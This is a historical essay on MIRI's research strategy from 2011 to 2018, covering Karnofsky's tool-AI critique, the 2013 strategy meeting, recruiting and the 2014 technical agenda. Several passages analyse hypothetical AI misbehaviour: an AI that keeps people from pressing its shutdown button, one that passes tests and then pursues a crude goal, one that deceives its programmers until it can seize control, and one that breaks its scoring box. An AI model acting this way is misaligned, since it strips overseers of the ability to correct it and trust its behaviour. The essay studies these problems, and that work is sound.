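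Muehlhauser, who read a draft of the critique, replied that its complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he defended the institute's recent improvements, which included consolidating its bank accounts. He also recalled that when he became director and phoned its advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. When Nate Soares later succeeded Muehlhauser, he wrote, as So8res, that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes", and pointed to the critique.

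The commenters had better answers on tool AI. One argued that calling a design a tool does little to make it safe, because most mathematical designs for a powerful AI are lethal and safe ones are rare. A system administrator said that once a program he had written to answer some question was reliable, he would let it act by itself, because he had other things to do. Tallinn had similarly argued in 2011 that someone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and then takes that step.

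These replies give good reasons to think that a tool would not stay a tool for long. They are weaker against Karnofsky's point about the order of work, since people could still learn a lot from the tool in the meantime. He also doubted that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would use a theory of friendliness.

Within a year the institute had made theory its main work. This went directly against Karnofsky's first objection, although a series of technical papers would partly meet his 2011 request for checkable achievements.

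### The change of 2013

The institute's new name dropped "Singularity" and added "Research". By his own account, Muehlhauser changed his mind at the beginning of 2013 and decided to put technical research ahead of research on strategic questions, such as how AI might arrive and what people could do about it.

Muehlhauser gave his reasons at a meeting on 27 October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of the meeting, and MIRI (2014) summarizes the disagreements and explains that the transcript was edited for clarity and privacy. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he kept hearing, and saying, that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was. He brought two friends from Stanford who shared his doubts: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded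 the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky spoke for MIRI. Muehlhauser was explaining the decision to critics about ten months later, so his account may make it seem more orderly than it was.

Muehlhauser said his reasons differed from Yudkowsky's because he was less confident about how AI would develop. One was that MIRI needed to start making technical progress "since no one else will". Another was that some strategic insights would come only from doing the research. For example, an AI with almost the right values might be worse than one that wipes out humanity to make paperclips. If there are many such near misses, a project that gets most of the way to safety could do more harm than one that never tries. Muehlhauser did not expect to learn how common they are "from a philosopher's chair".

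His other reasons had less to do with the results. Technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he hoped to get those people thinking about strategy too. He was already recruiting participants from MIRI's research workshops for a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Academics were also more interested in technical work. Finally, other groups had taken over much of the institute's earlier work. These included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which the institute had helped to launch.

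Muehlhauser was unusually open with Karnofsky about wanting talented recruits and academic attention, though he did not mention donors. Neither reason shows that the theorems would make AI safer. He had little to gain from admitting these motives, so they were probably real.

Yudkowsky's case was simpler. Civilization was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect it to start, so his answer was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing an AI project results thirty years later that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start.

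Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared this to autopilot software, which has a very different architecture from a program that only has to work. By 2013 he thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and he took that as a reason to design something else.

### Statistics, proofs and context changes

Much of the argument in the room was about what tests can show. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee to do exactly what it promised. If somebody draws from the same barrel 1,000 times without a failure, he would accept that the next draw has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. A standard formula gives about that figure. If the draws are independent and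 every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after $n$ successes in a row

$$P(\text{next draw fails}) = \frac{1}{n+2},$$

which is 1/1,002 for 1,000 successes. The formula does not apply to a draw from some other barrel, and Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent AI would be one.

He imagined an AI that has made people happy in 10,000 tests. Its real goal is to produce smiles, and so far the only way it can do that is to make people happy. Later it becomes able to cover the world in pictures of smiling faces. Its goal has not changed, but the programmers never knew that goal because they had looked only at its behavior.

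Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They said the AI would need a detailed understanding of people to produce smiles, and it was strange to combine that with such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that an AI finds out about mistaken beliefs because "reality bites back". A machine that thinks things fall upward soon runs into trouble, but it gets no such feedback if a tenth of its goals are wrong. He said that working was necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe.

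This is a good answer to the claim that a capable AI would correct itself, though it does not show that programmers would choose such a bad goal or fail to notice it. Steinhardt accepted that specifying goals was a real problem but expected companies to work on it because they would want AI to do things that nobody could specify by hand. Researchers had already written programs that inferred an expert driver's goals from his driving. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had told those programs in advance which roads were smooth, bumpy or slippery. He asked who was working on the general problem, and Steinhardt said he did not know of anyone.

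Yudkowsky estimated that getting the goal right would take 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would go into building the rest of the AI so that it kept pursuing that goal as it improved itself. This explains much of why MIRI's mathematics dealt mainly with reasoning and self-modification, and much less with what people value.

He wanted to prove theorems about the AI's own reasoning, not about the outside world. He thought formal logic was well suited to transistors but poorly suited to the environment, where an AI has to deal in probabilities. Ideally, the theorems would show that each rewrite could be expected to improve the AI's reasoning without adding an independent chance of error.

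Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He described a sliding scale, where the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a project builders could add it. Amodei asked whether a general vision system would be unsafe as part of a friendly AI if Google had built it by statistical learning and nobody could say exactly what was going on inside it. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include such a system, but he worried about learned processes that decided how the AI would rewrite itself, and about what the algorithms of the time might do on a computer the size of the moon.

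Yudkowsky later said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky knew about the newer "deep belief networks" but put them in a different class because researchers could look at the units inside and see what categories the system was forming. He thought people in AI now liked theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. The far larger networks of the next decade turned out to be very hard to interpret.

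Amodei called transparency, or how easily people could see inside an AI, "the linchpin point" of the argument. Yudkowsky said that if friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He was pessimistic because he thought researchers find an algorithm that works before they try to interpret it, and if that is hard, they give up and use it anyway. Steinhardt thought researchers did both together, since they have to understand a system to some extent to debug it. In hindsight, the disagreement was a good reason to run experiments on trained networks, because theorems about ideal agents could not settle how readable those networks would be.

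### Waiting for a better laboratory

Karnofsky still thought that MIRI was working too early. He said the right laboratory was one where "you're able to poke your AI", not the existing one of pure theory. He denied that he was underestimating the problem. He thought it was so hard that people had essentially no chance of solving it without better tools, and that a small team Yudkowsky had trained himself would not solve it. He believed it needed to become an academic field like string theory.

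Yudkowsky said he would find that more attractive if he could imagine how everybody would learn to build a friendly AI without anybody having learned to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. He also doubted that a harmless tool would arrive in time. He said a question-answering system with no goals might be possible, but it would take 50 years longer than friendly AI because its builders could not use a goal-directed AI to help design it. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers without having goals. Nobody could test whether such aids would be enough, and the disagreement was again about a hard takeoff, or how fast the last stages of AI development would go.

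They also disagreed about how to interest academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought MIRI could describe a problem in plain English and leave trained people to formalize it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI itself would have to make a problem precise enough to be 50% or 80% solved before it could hand the rest to anyone. The following January, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt suggested starting from known failures in badly engineered software and from the growing number of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a piece along those lines, but said some people were not excited about that framing.

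The need for precise problems had already affected what MIRI worked on. Steinhardt had assumed that it studied the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a machine has in trusting its successor's proofs, because an AI's builders would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky told him that it was a place to start on self-reference, and that it might not be an obstacle to real AI. "It's crisp and mathy, and people can work on it," he said, and he had found it extremely difficult to come up with other problems like that. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a utility function that nobody had written down. Yudkowsky found that problem interesting too, but he could not state it as crisply.

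This is some of the best evidence about the choice of topics, because someone writing a fundraising appeal would be unlikely to say that a main line of research might have nothing to do with real AI. It shows that Yudkowsky valued this problem largely because people could start working on it, and that he expected the insights to carry over to more important problems that were harder to state.

### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

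In a short 2013 essay for MIRI, *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser explained why he expected this kind of work to produce results. His model was the study of causation. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what, and some believed that it always took an experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that can infer causes from observations in seconds.

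For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a sprinkler on a random timer also runs on half of them. Either one makes the lawn wet. Knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help you work out whether it rained, unless you also know that the lawn is wet. In that case, if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained, and if it was on, the chance of rain is only one half. If the wet lawn had instead caused the other two, or been a link in a chain between them, rain and sprinkler would normally be correlated over all days, and the correlation would disappear once you knew the state of the lawn. So someone who sees only the records can infer that rain and sprinkler both act on the lawn, provided that nothing unrecorded is affecting them and no effects cancel out by coincidence. Even then, the records aren't enough to distinguish a chain from a common cause.

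Muehlhauser placed the problems of friendly AI at different stages on the path from vague ideas to mathematics to engineering. Some were still vague wishes, such as wanting an AI to stay beneficial while it rewrites itself and to leave room for moral progress. MIRI had turned toy versions of two parts of the self-modification problem into mathematics, but he did not claim that those parts were solved. Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting hypotheses by simplicity that AIXI uses, was already mathematics, but engineers had approximated it only for very limited purposes.

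He also wrote, as a warning, that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that Solomonoff induction was a perfect theory of how to learn from experience, and he thought they were wrong for subtle reasons. One danger he mentioned at the October meeting was that an AI that could learn only by approximating Solomonoff induction could never represent certain hypotheses, even if they were true.

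This is close to Karnofsky's worry about a flawless proof that uses the wrong definition of "safe". Muehlhauser thought this problem made careful philosophy urgent, since a mistake could be fatal once somebody built a self-improving AI. Causation is also a rather favorable example, because researchers could try Pearl's methods on plenty of data sets and find out where the mathematics had left something out. They couldn't test MIRI's methods this way in 2013, because nobody had a self-improving AI.

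Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had run into this difficulty at the meeting. Yudkowsky posed the open problem of describing an AI that keeps its shutdown button working as it modifies itself. Steinhardt proposed a machine that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. That design is precise and probably easy to build, but it leaves out what makes the problem hard. An AI that is trying to stack red blocks as high as possible has a reason to block the button, because it will build a lower stack if somebody turns it off. Steinhardt then suggested that the AI should build the highest stack it could while always obeying the signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could obey every signal it received and still stop people from sending one, and Steinhardt agreed.

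Steinhardt did not think the full problem was the right one to work on yet, because it depended on solving others first, such as how to describe an AI that reasons sensibly about an environment it is part of. This sounded to Yudkowsky as though the problem was not yet crisp enough.

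## 2012 to 2015: available mathematicians and neglected problems

Late in 2011, the Singularity Institute had very few people who were good at making vague problems precise. Nobody on its staff had a PhD. According to a contributor to a LessWrong discussion from about that time (*How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*), Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the technical work, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff. Yudkowsky was also busy with his writing and reluctant to release anything that might help somebody build an AI. The contributor thought recruiting and secrecy were the big problems.

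### Looking for young mathematicians

Muehlhauser, who worked on recruiting, wrote in a June 2012 LessWrong post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, that much of the work on friendly AI would require new mathematics, so the institute was looking for people good at mathematics and computer science. It wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers, and were supposedly better at inventing new mathematics.

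The claim about age was shaky. One commenter summarized a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked at around 30 and later fell to less than a quarter of the peak, although the average quality of a contribution stayed the same. The commenter also recalled other studies that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive. Muehlhauser's other two reasons are about who would be willing to come, so they don't depend on who does the best mathematics.

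He thought one of the best ways to reach such people was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. A surprising number of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, he said, and the institute was looking into printing the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan to give away to more of them. Another way was SPARC, a summer program that would teach rationality, but not existential risk, to high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It would cost about $30,000. When a commenter asked what SPARC offered that established mathematics camps didn't, part of the answer was that it put students in contact with the institute.

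In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, from the same month, Muehlhauser described the people he wanted as "superhero mathematicians". They would have the ability of a medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to turn down offers from Google or a hedge fund. He admitted that the number of people who qualified might be close to zero, so the institute would have to create some. He thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other qualities, so he proposed to look for that first, then teach the recruits about rationality and AI risk, and finally give the best of them a three-month trial.

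With the search in that order, someone with excellent philosophical judgment but ordinary mathematical ability would never reach the second stage. One commenter complained that the plan seemed to pair one philosophically minded person, Yudkowsky, with a team of mathematicians, and asked how they would catch his mistakes. Others doubted that olympiads were a good test. A contest problem has a known answer and takes at most a few hours, while the institute was still working out what its problems were.

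However, people with this kind of talent were easy to approach. One gold medalist wrote that in the 20 years since the contest, nobody had contacted them about a project that needed mathematical ability.

### The people who came

The first research workshop, in November 2012, brought together Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. Christiano had won a silver medal at the olympiad, studied mathematics at MIT and started a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. The group found a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 strategy meeting, Christiano was still developing the result and had just given a talk on it at Harvard.

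MIRI hired slowly at first. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined as researchers in 2014, followed in 2015 by Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant (MIRI 2016). LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant had doctorates in mathematics, and Fallenstein had also studied mathematics. Taylor had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, and Soares had been a software engineer at Google. Yudkowsky was self-taught and had never attended high school. None of the six new researchers had trained as a philosopher or made a career of training neural networks.

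None of them can have been SPARC students, since a 17-year-old who attended in 2012 was only 20 in 2015. But SPARC did bring the institute closer to people who were already good at mathematics and wanted to teach it, such as Critch, who had helped to found the program.

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), MIRI confirmed that it selected researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science rather than for expertise in forecasting or politics. Soares, who had just become executive director, told forum readers in June 2015 that the team had only three people, with a fourth due in August. They were trying to run workshops, assess possible recruits, attend conferences, do research, write it up and publish it. He said MIRI needed talent more than money, though he expected that to reverse by the end of the year if hiring went well.

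Not every good mathematician was suited to MIRI's research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written when MIRI was trying to hire engineers, Nate Soares (2018) said that until then MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". He seems to have meant someone like the ideal researcher Taylor described in MIRI (2016), who can think about a thorny philosophical problem and break off a part of it to state mathematically.

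The low cost of theory helps explain how such a small group could do it, but not why the group didn't run experiments. Theory needed hardly any equipment, and a workshop took only a room, a whiteboard and some plane tickets. But experiments on neural networks could also be inexpensive at the time. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton spent about six days training the network that won that year's best-known image-recognition contest. They used two graphics cards made for video games, which MIRI could have afforded.

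### Whether the staff shaped the agenda

The backgrounds of MIRI's mathematicians explain a lot about its original choice to do mathematics if it made that choice because they were the people who turned up, but little if it hired them because it had already decided that it needed mathematics.

The dates suggest that the decision came first. In September 2011, more than a year before the first workshop, Muehlhauser remarked that the institute asked programmers whether they were brilliant at math. Yudkowsky had demanded even earlier a design that its builders understand in advance.

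A commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* guessed that the institute's interest in olympiads came from meeting Christiano. Someone replied, "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul." Another commenter, apparently Christiano himself judging by the details, doubted that he had much influenced how the institute saw potential researchers. He called himself a very marginal medalist who could easily have missed the medal.

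Soares also adapted himself to the agenda. He later said MIRI's list of recommended courses had started his move from programmer to researcher. He wrote MIRI's updated list, which began with set theory, logic, computability and probability. In it he warned readers that the research was mainly mathematics, not the software engineering or machine learning many of them expected.

But the institute also considered what would attract mathematicians. Before the institute changed its name, Luke Muehlhauser used *Mathematicians and mathletes the Singularity Institute wants* to invite olympiad winners, top scorers in the Putnam (a contest for North American undergraduates) and successful academics to help with its strategy. He asked them what the institute would need to recruit young people like them. The most common answers were some previous technical results and one or two "cool people" already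 on the team. Most respondents did not care about peer review. Muehlhauser warned that people are often wrong about their own motives and said he was collecting other kinds of evidence.

If those answers were right, the institute had to prove some theorems before it could attract people who would prove more. That would be a reason to do mathematics even if the theorems didn't make AI safer. Muehlhauser's 2012 recruiting ideas included a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, which he hoped would interest mathematicians who did not think AI risk was important. Such a document could include problems partly because they were fun to work on.

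The researchers had more influence after they joined. In 2016 MIRI began dividing its time between its 2014 agenda and a new one, led by Taylor, about the machine learning systems of the near future. In MIRI (2016), Soares called this a natural consequence of hiring people with their own perspectives, not a change of strategy. The research had therefore changed within about a year of somebody with a different background joining.

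MIRI probably wanted to take a mathematical approach before it had mathematicians on staff, and the mathematicians then probably did a lot to determine which problems it worked on and for how long. Its hiring would have strengthened this effect. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require "extremely close fit" on research taste, and that many of the staff had arrived with a taste for getting the foundations right. Because MIRI hired people who already shared its sense of which problems mattered, their later agreement is weak evidence that it chose the right ones.

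At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians were the right people to look for. He thought Muehlhauser's emphasis on intelligence was oversimplified, because people have different skills and those of mathematicians might not be the best for the job. MIRI could not easily check this because it had not hired anyone very different from them.

### The philosophers at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is a rough comparison for MIRI. Staff at both worried about the same sort of machine, but many of FHI's best-known researchers, including Bostrom and Toby Ord, were philosophers.

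They mostly did different work. Soares told forum readers in 2015 that most people there studied strategic questions, such as what the path to AI might look like and what could reduce the danger, and considered possible government policies. He named Stuart Armstrong, who had a doctorate in mathematics, as someone there who was doing alignment research "in the same vein as ours".

This fits the idea that people choose problems they are trained to work on, though there are exceptions. Soares thought that Owain Evans, who had recently joined, might also be working directly on alignment. Evans had a doctorate from MIT's philosophy department, where he had used probabilistic models to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

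The two institutes were also dividing up the work, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Muehlhauser had given the existence of groups like the Oxford institute as one reason for MIRI to leave strategy to them. Soares recalled that in 2014 MIRI sent some potential donors to Oxford because the institute there had a much larger funding gap. Two cooperating organizations can be expected to specialize in what each does best relative to the other, so philosophers would end up doing strategy and mathematicians proving theorems even if everyone cared only about results.

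### The value of one more researcher

MIRI's other argument from its position was that hardly anyone else was working on these problems. Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives, and the reason it matters is that the first people to study a subject can usually pick the easiest and most valuable questions. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that $n$ researchers working on a topic produce results worth

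$$V(n) = 100 \ln(1+n)$$

points in total, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra researcher then adds less than the one before.

| Researchers already on the topic | Total value so far | Added by one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 138.6 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 239.8 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 461.5 | 1.0 |

The crowded topic has produced by far the most, but the last column is more relevant to somebody choosing where to work. The first researcher on an empty topic adds about 70 times as much as the 101st on a crowded one, so the crowded topic would have to be about 70 times as important to be the better choice.

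The numbers are invented, and the shape of the curve is an assumption. Returns may rise before they fall. Three isolated researchers may achieve very little if they have nobody to check their work, and a journal or a graduate program is only worth starting once there are enough people to use it. Karnofsky had something like this in mind in 2013 when he said the problem needed a whole academic field.

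Soares and Fallenstein applied the argument when they chose the topics for the 2014 agenda. A problem had to be "uncrowded", among other criteria, and they said this was the main reason they left out program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification for every possible input. They called verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but a vibrant community was already studying it.

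Leaving out verification is good evidence that they chose problems partly because others neglected them. Verification consists of proofs about programs, so it should have appealed to people who liked logic, and it was clearly relevant to an AI that rewrites its own code. Had they chosen topics only by taste, they would probably have kept it. Leaving it out did little harm, however, because they could use other people's results. By 2016 MIRI was using HOL, an existing proof system, to build a toy world containing a reasoner that could read the world's source code. Specialists in verification had little reason to try this.

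Neglect explains less about why MIRI chose theory over experiments. In 2014 hardly anyone was running experiments on long-term AI safety either, so both topics would have been near the top of the table. To prefer theory, MIRI had to predict what other people would do later. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that "normal" AI research might never solve. If nobody works on a topic today but 100 people will join before the results are needed, the total will be about 461.5 points without MIRI, and one more researcher will add only 1.0 points.

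MIRI's staff thought that AI companies would fix many of the faults of ordinary systems in the course of making them work, but saw no reason to expect this work to produce a theory of reliable agents. Asked in June 2015 whether anyone else was working toward a theoretical understanding of highly reliable advanced agents, Soares replied, "not to my knowledge, no."

Yet when another reader asked him for the most neglected part of reducing existential risk, he named policy work and international coordination. If MIRI had chosen its work by neglect alone, it should have pursued those instead. Its researchers were much better placed to work on mathematics, and they seem to have used neglect mainly to choose among subjects they could already work on.

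### Why experts leave a topic alone

A topic may be neglected because experts have looked at it and decided that it leads nowhere. The 70-fold advantage in the illustration disappears if the neglected topic has less than a 1-in-70 chance of being useful, assuming that the crowded topic is certain to be useful and equally valuable. Nobody could measure that chance for MIRI's research, although Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy later gave rough estimates. Experts' lack of interest is at least some evidence that the chance is low.

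The strength of this evidence depends on why the experts stayed away. Academics have to publish regularly, especially early in their careers, so they have a reason to avoid a problem that might take five years and produce nothing. They also have to teach, apply for grants and sit on committees. MIRI's researchers had almost none of these duties, and the staff submitted their papers and booked their travel.

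Reputation also mattered. Soares said in 2015 that journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation". A year later he reported that a number of AI researchers, some of them prominent, had told him privately that they had largely agreed with the safety concerns for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so. If so, their silence was weaker evidence against the subject than it looked. But Soares was the director of MIRI, and people who thought the concerns were nonsense had less reason to seek him out.

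Stigma is a good explanation for the shortage of research on superintelligent machines, but a worse one for the neglect of logical uncertainty, which people can study without connecting it to AI risk. The logician Haim Gaifman published on assigning probabilities to logical statements in the 1960s, and neither he nor the few who followed him had an embarrassing motive to hide. If few people worked on the problem for 50 years, it was probably either very hard or not very useful for what others were doing.

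MIRI's researchers had a partial reply to this as well. They wanted different things from the same subjects. In decision theory, philosophers usually ask which choice seems reasonable to a person in a given situation. Soares said that MIRI asked how to program a deterministic robot to choose well. A subject studied for decades can still contain a question that nobody has had reason to ask. But in that case, other experts' lack of interest is neither a warning nor a sign of an opportunity, so MIRI has to show on other grounds that the question is worth answering.

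### When other groups arrived

The shortage of people working on AI safety began to ease in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico that January, and Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, mostly for research grants. One of the larger grants went to MIRI. By late 2016 people were also working on safety at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and a new center at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Soares thought the turning point might have been *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents in machine learning systems. Christiano co-wrote it, as did Amodei and Steinhardt, the two skeptics from the 2013 meeting.

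In 2013 Muehlhauser had said that MIRI needed to make technical progress "since no one else will". MIRI could no longer say this, and instead said that no one else would do certain kinds of research. In MIRI's answers that October, Soares expected academia and industry to leave a few important gaps by default. He said he would think MIRI less important if convinced that there were no such gaps, or that others would fill them anyway. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another researcher, said that MIRI would be much less crucial if academia or industry were already doing all the important safety research, unless MIRI moved to whatever was still neglected.

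MIRI's staff did apply this reasoning to outreach. OpenAI was better placed to persuade skeptical researchers that the long-term risk was serious, so MIRI became more confident in its plan to do less of that itself. MIRI was spending roughly six hours on research for every hour on outreach.

MIRI's research priorities hardly changed. Soares said the list of big open problems he had given in 2015 was "largely unchanged", even though far more people were now working on AI safety. This suggests that the general shortage of safety researchers was not why MIRI kept working on agent theory. The narrower claim that these particular topics were neglected still held, since hardly any of the newcomers were studying logical uncertainty or decision theory, but it would also have held if the newcomers thought those topics were useless.

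One reader asked why an organization that looked for neglected work was moving into machine learning, the most crowded part of AI. Taylor replied that the safety questions she was studying were themselves still neglected. She conceded that other people might have worked on some of them anyway, perhaps much later, but thought this was outweighed by other considerations, namely that machine learning systems were easier to think about because they were concrete, and that good early papers could give later researchers something to build on.

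She also pointed out that if advanced AI came soon, less safety research would have been done by then. In terms of the earlier illustration, perhaps only 10 people would have worked on a topic if AI arrived early, compared with 100 if it arrived late, so one more researcher would add 8.7 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second. That is a reason to favor work that would be useful if AI came early, when its builders would probably use something close to existing machine learning. So by 2016, the argument from neglect could also support moving some effort away from the theory of ideal agents.

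## 2014 to 2018: the published argument that theory must come first

Between 2014 and 2018, MIRI published an argument for theory that did not depend on who else was working on safety. The argument was that a good test result can't make anyone confident in a smarter-than-human AI unless they understand why it should keep behaving well after the test. Researchers did not yet have the concepts they needed for that understanding, and MIRI thought mathematicians could start developing them before such an AI was built.

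Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda used a 2002 experiment to show what tests can miss. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell searched for a circuit that oscillates, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the ones that work best. One of the solutions was a radio that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would have been useless in a room without one. A search on a simulated board would never have found this trick, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio waves, and the programmers would have had no warning of it. But Bird and Layzell learned about the radio from an experiment, and they probably could not have predicted it from a theory of ideal oscillators either.

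Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding as well as tests. For them, understanding meant knowing exactly what problem an AI is supposed to solve and why a particular design should solve it. The second part has to wait until there is a design, but they thought work on the first could begin at once, even if smarter-than-human AI was decades away.

### Four filters

The agenda's topics had to meet four criteria. They had to be tractable (concrete enough for immediate progress), uncrowded, and focused (useful for aligning AI in particular, not just for making it more intelligent). They also had to be problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

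The last filter was there because early AIs will presumably do much of the later research. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, and almost any goal would give it a reason to do so. But if an AI has a reason to deceive its programmers, they can't trust it to work out how to make AIs accept correction.

People also have to know what to ask an AI for. Someone who understands probability theory can ask for faster approximations to Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of updating probabilities on evidence. Without that theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in a belief, and they would have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one.

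Soares and Fallenstein judged their own topics "certainly not very crowded" and thought progress was likely, though they were less certain of complete solutions. The topics were weakest on focus. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI research, and that progress might make any intelligent system easier to build. They argued that people might reach superintelligence without that progress, using heuristics they did not understand, but would be unlikely to be able to align the result. When Soares listed the filters again in a 2015 post for MIRI, he gave three and left out focus.

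By 2018, Nate Soares thought it was very hard to predict whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory (Soares 2018). Given only that a number is between 4 and 9, a computer using interval arithmetic reports that its square root is between 2 and 3. This guards against rounding errors but never makes a calculation faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the invention of machine learning.

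None of the four filters tests whether a solution will fit the AI that people actually build. Soares and Fallenstein expected their topics to matter for almost any sufficiently advanced system, but they needed a separate argument for this expectation.

### A planet-sized computer that makes diamonds

In a 2015 MIRI post, Soares proposed finding research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. He claimed that answers to this question would help with AI of any design, called that claim controversial, and spent most of the post defending it.

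In his example, the task is to program a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The computer may use any method and take carbon from anything. The example therefore removes two of the usual difficulties, limited computing power and the vagueness of human values, but nobody knew how to write the program.

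Other tasks would be easy on such a computer. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer can then do roughly what AIXI does, but with only the programs up to some length. Say that just two programs still fit everything the box has done, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The first predicts a score of 10 for answer A and 6 for answer B, while the second predicts 2 for A and 10 for B. The expected scores are

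$$A:\ \tfrac{3}{4}\times 10+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 2=8 \qquad\qquad B:\ \tfrac{3}{4}\times 6+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 10=7,$$

so the computer gives answer A. It has no need to know what either program represents, or whether there is a cat in the picture. It only has to read the predicted score, which always comes through the same channel.

The box has to be indestructible because the computer searches through every plan. If the computer could break the box, the best plan would very likely be to open it and fix the score at the maximum.

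Each program simulates a world to predict what the computer's cameras will see. Any diamond is in that simulated world rather than in the camera data, so the computer has to find the carbon atoms in the simulation and count those bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the computer first models the world with a program that lists atoms and their positions. The programmers can write a counter that finds the diamonds in this list. Later the computer finds a program that predicts its observations better, but this one describes the world in terms of quantum fields and has no list of atoms. The counter now returns zero for every plan, so the computer cannot rank one plan above another, even though the diamonds are still there. Soares and Fallenstein called this the problem of ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a description treats as existing.

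A much smaller change in the model of physics can cause trouble too. The programmers defined diamond in terms of carbon atoms, but once the model includes neutrons, carbon comes in several forms. One of them, carbon-14, slowly decays into nitrogen, and the definition does not specify whether to count it.

The programmers could restore the score by having someone press a button whenever the computer does something useful for making diamonds. The computer would then maximize button presses, and if it were much cleverer than the person at the button, it might find easier ways to get them than doing useful work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that punishing the computer for trying to seize control would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it could succeed.

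The example shows a real gap in the theory of agents like AIXI. *Unbounded analysis*, an undated entry from Arbital, a website of technical explanations to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the strongest reason to think the gap matters in practice. It states that if you can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, you definitely can't solve it with less. This is true of programs, since any program that runs on a laptop would also run on a computer with unlimited power, but it is less clearly true of people, who can train a working program without first being able to write down an ideal solution.

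In 2018, Soares accepted that people could presumably reach advanced AI by trial and error, since evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding it. But evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and they still invented birth control, so the same process could produce an AI that doesn't pursue the goal it was selected for. He therefore argued that making an AI safe requires understanding it, even though people may be able to build one without that understanding.

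The list of unsolved problems also depends on what the researcher assumes is available. Soares mentioned in a note that, instead of unlimited computing power, people could assume reliable predictions of human behavior and ask whether those would be enough to build an aligned AI. Others were already pursuing that approach, which leaves a different set of problems to solve.

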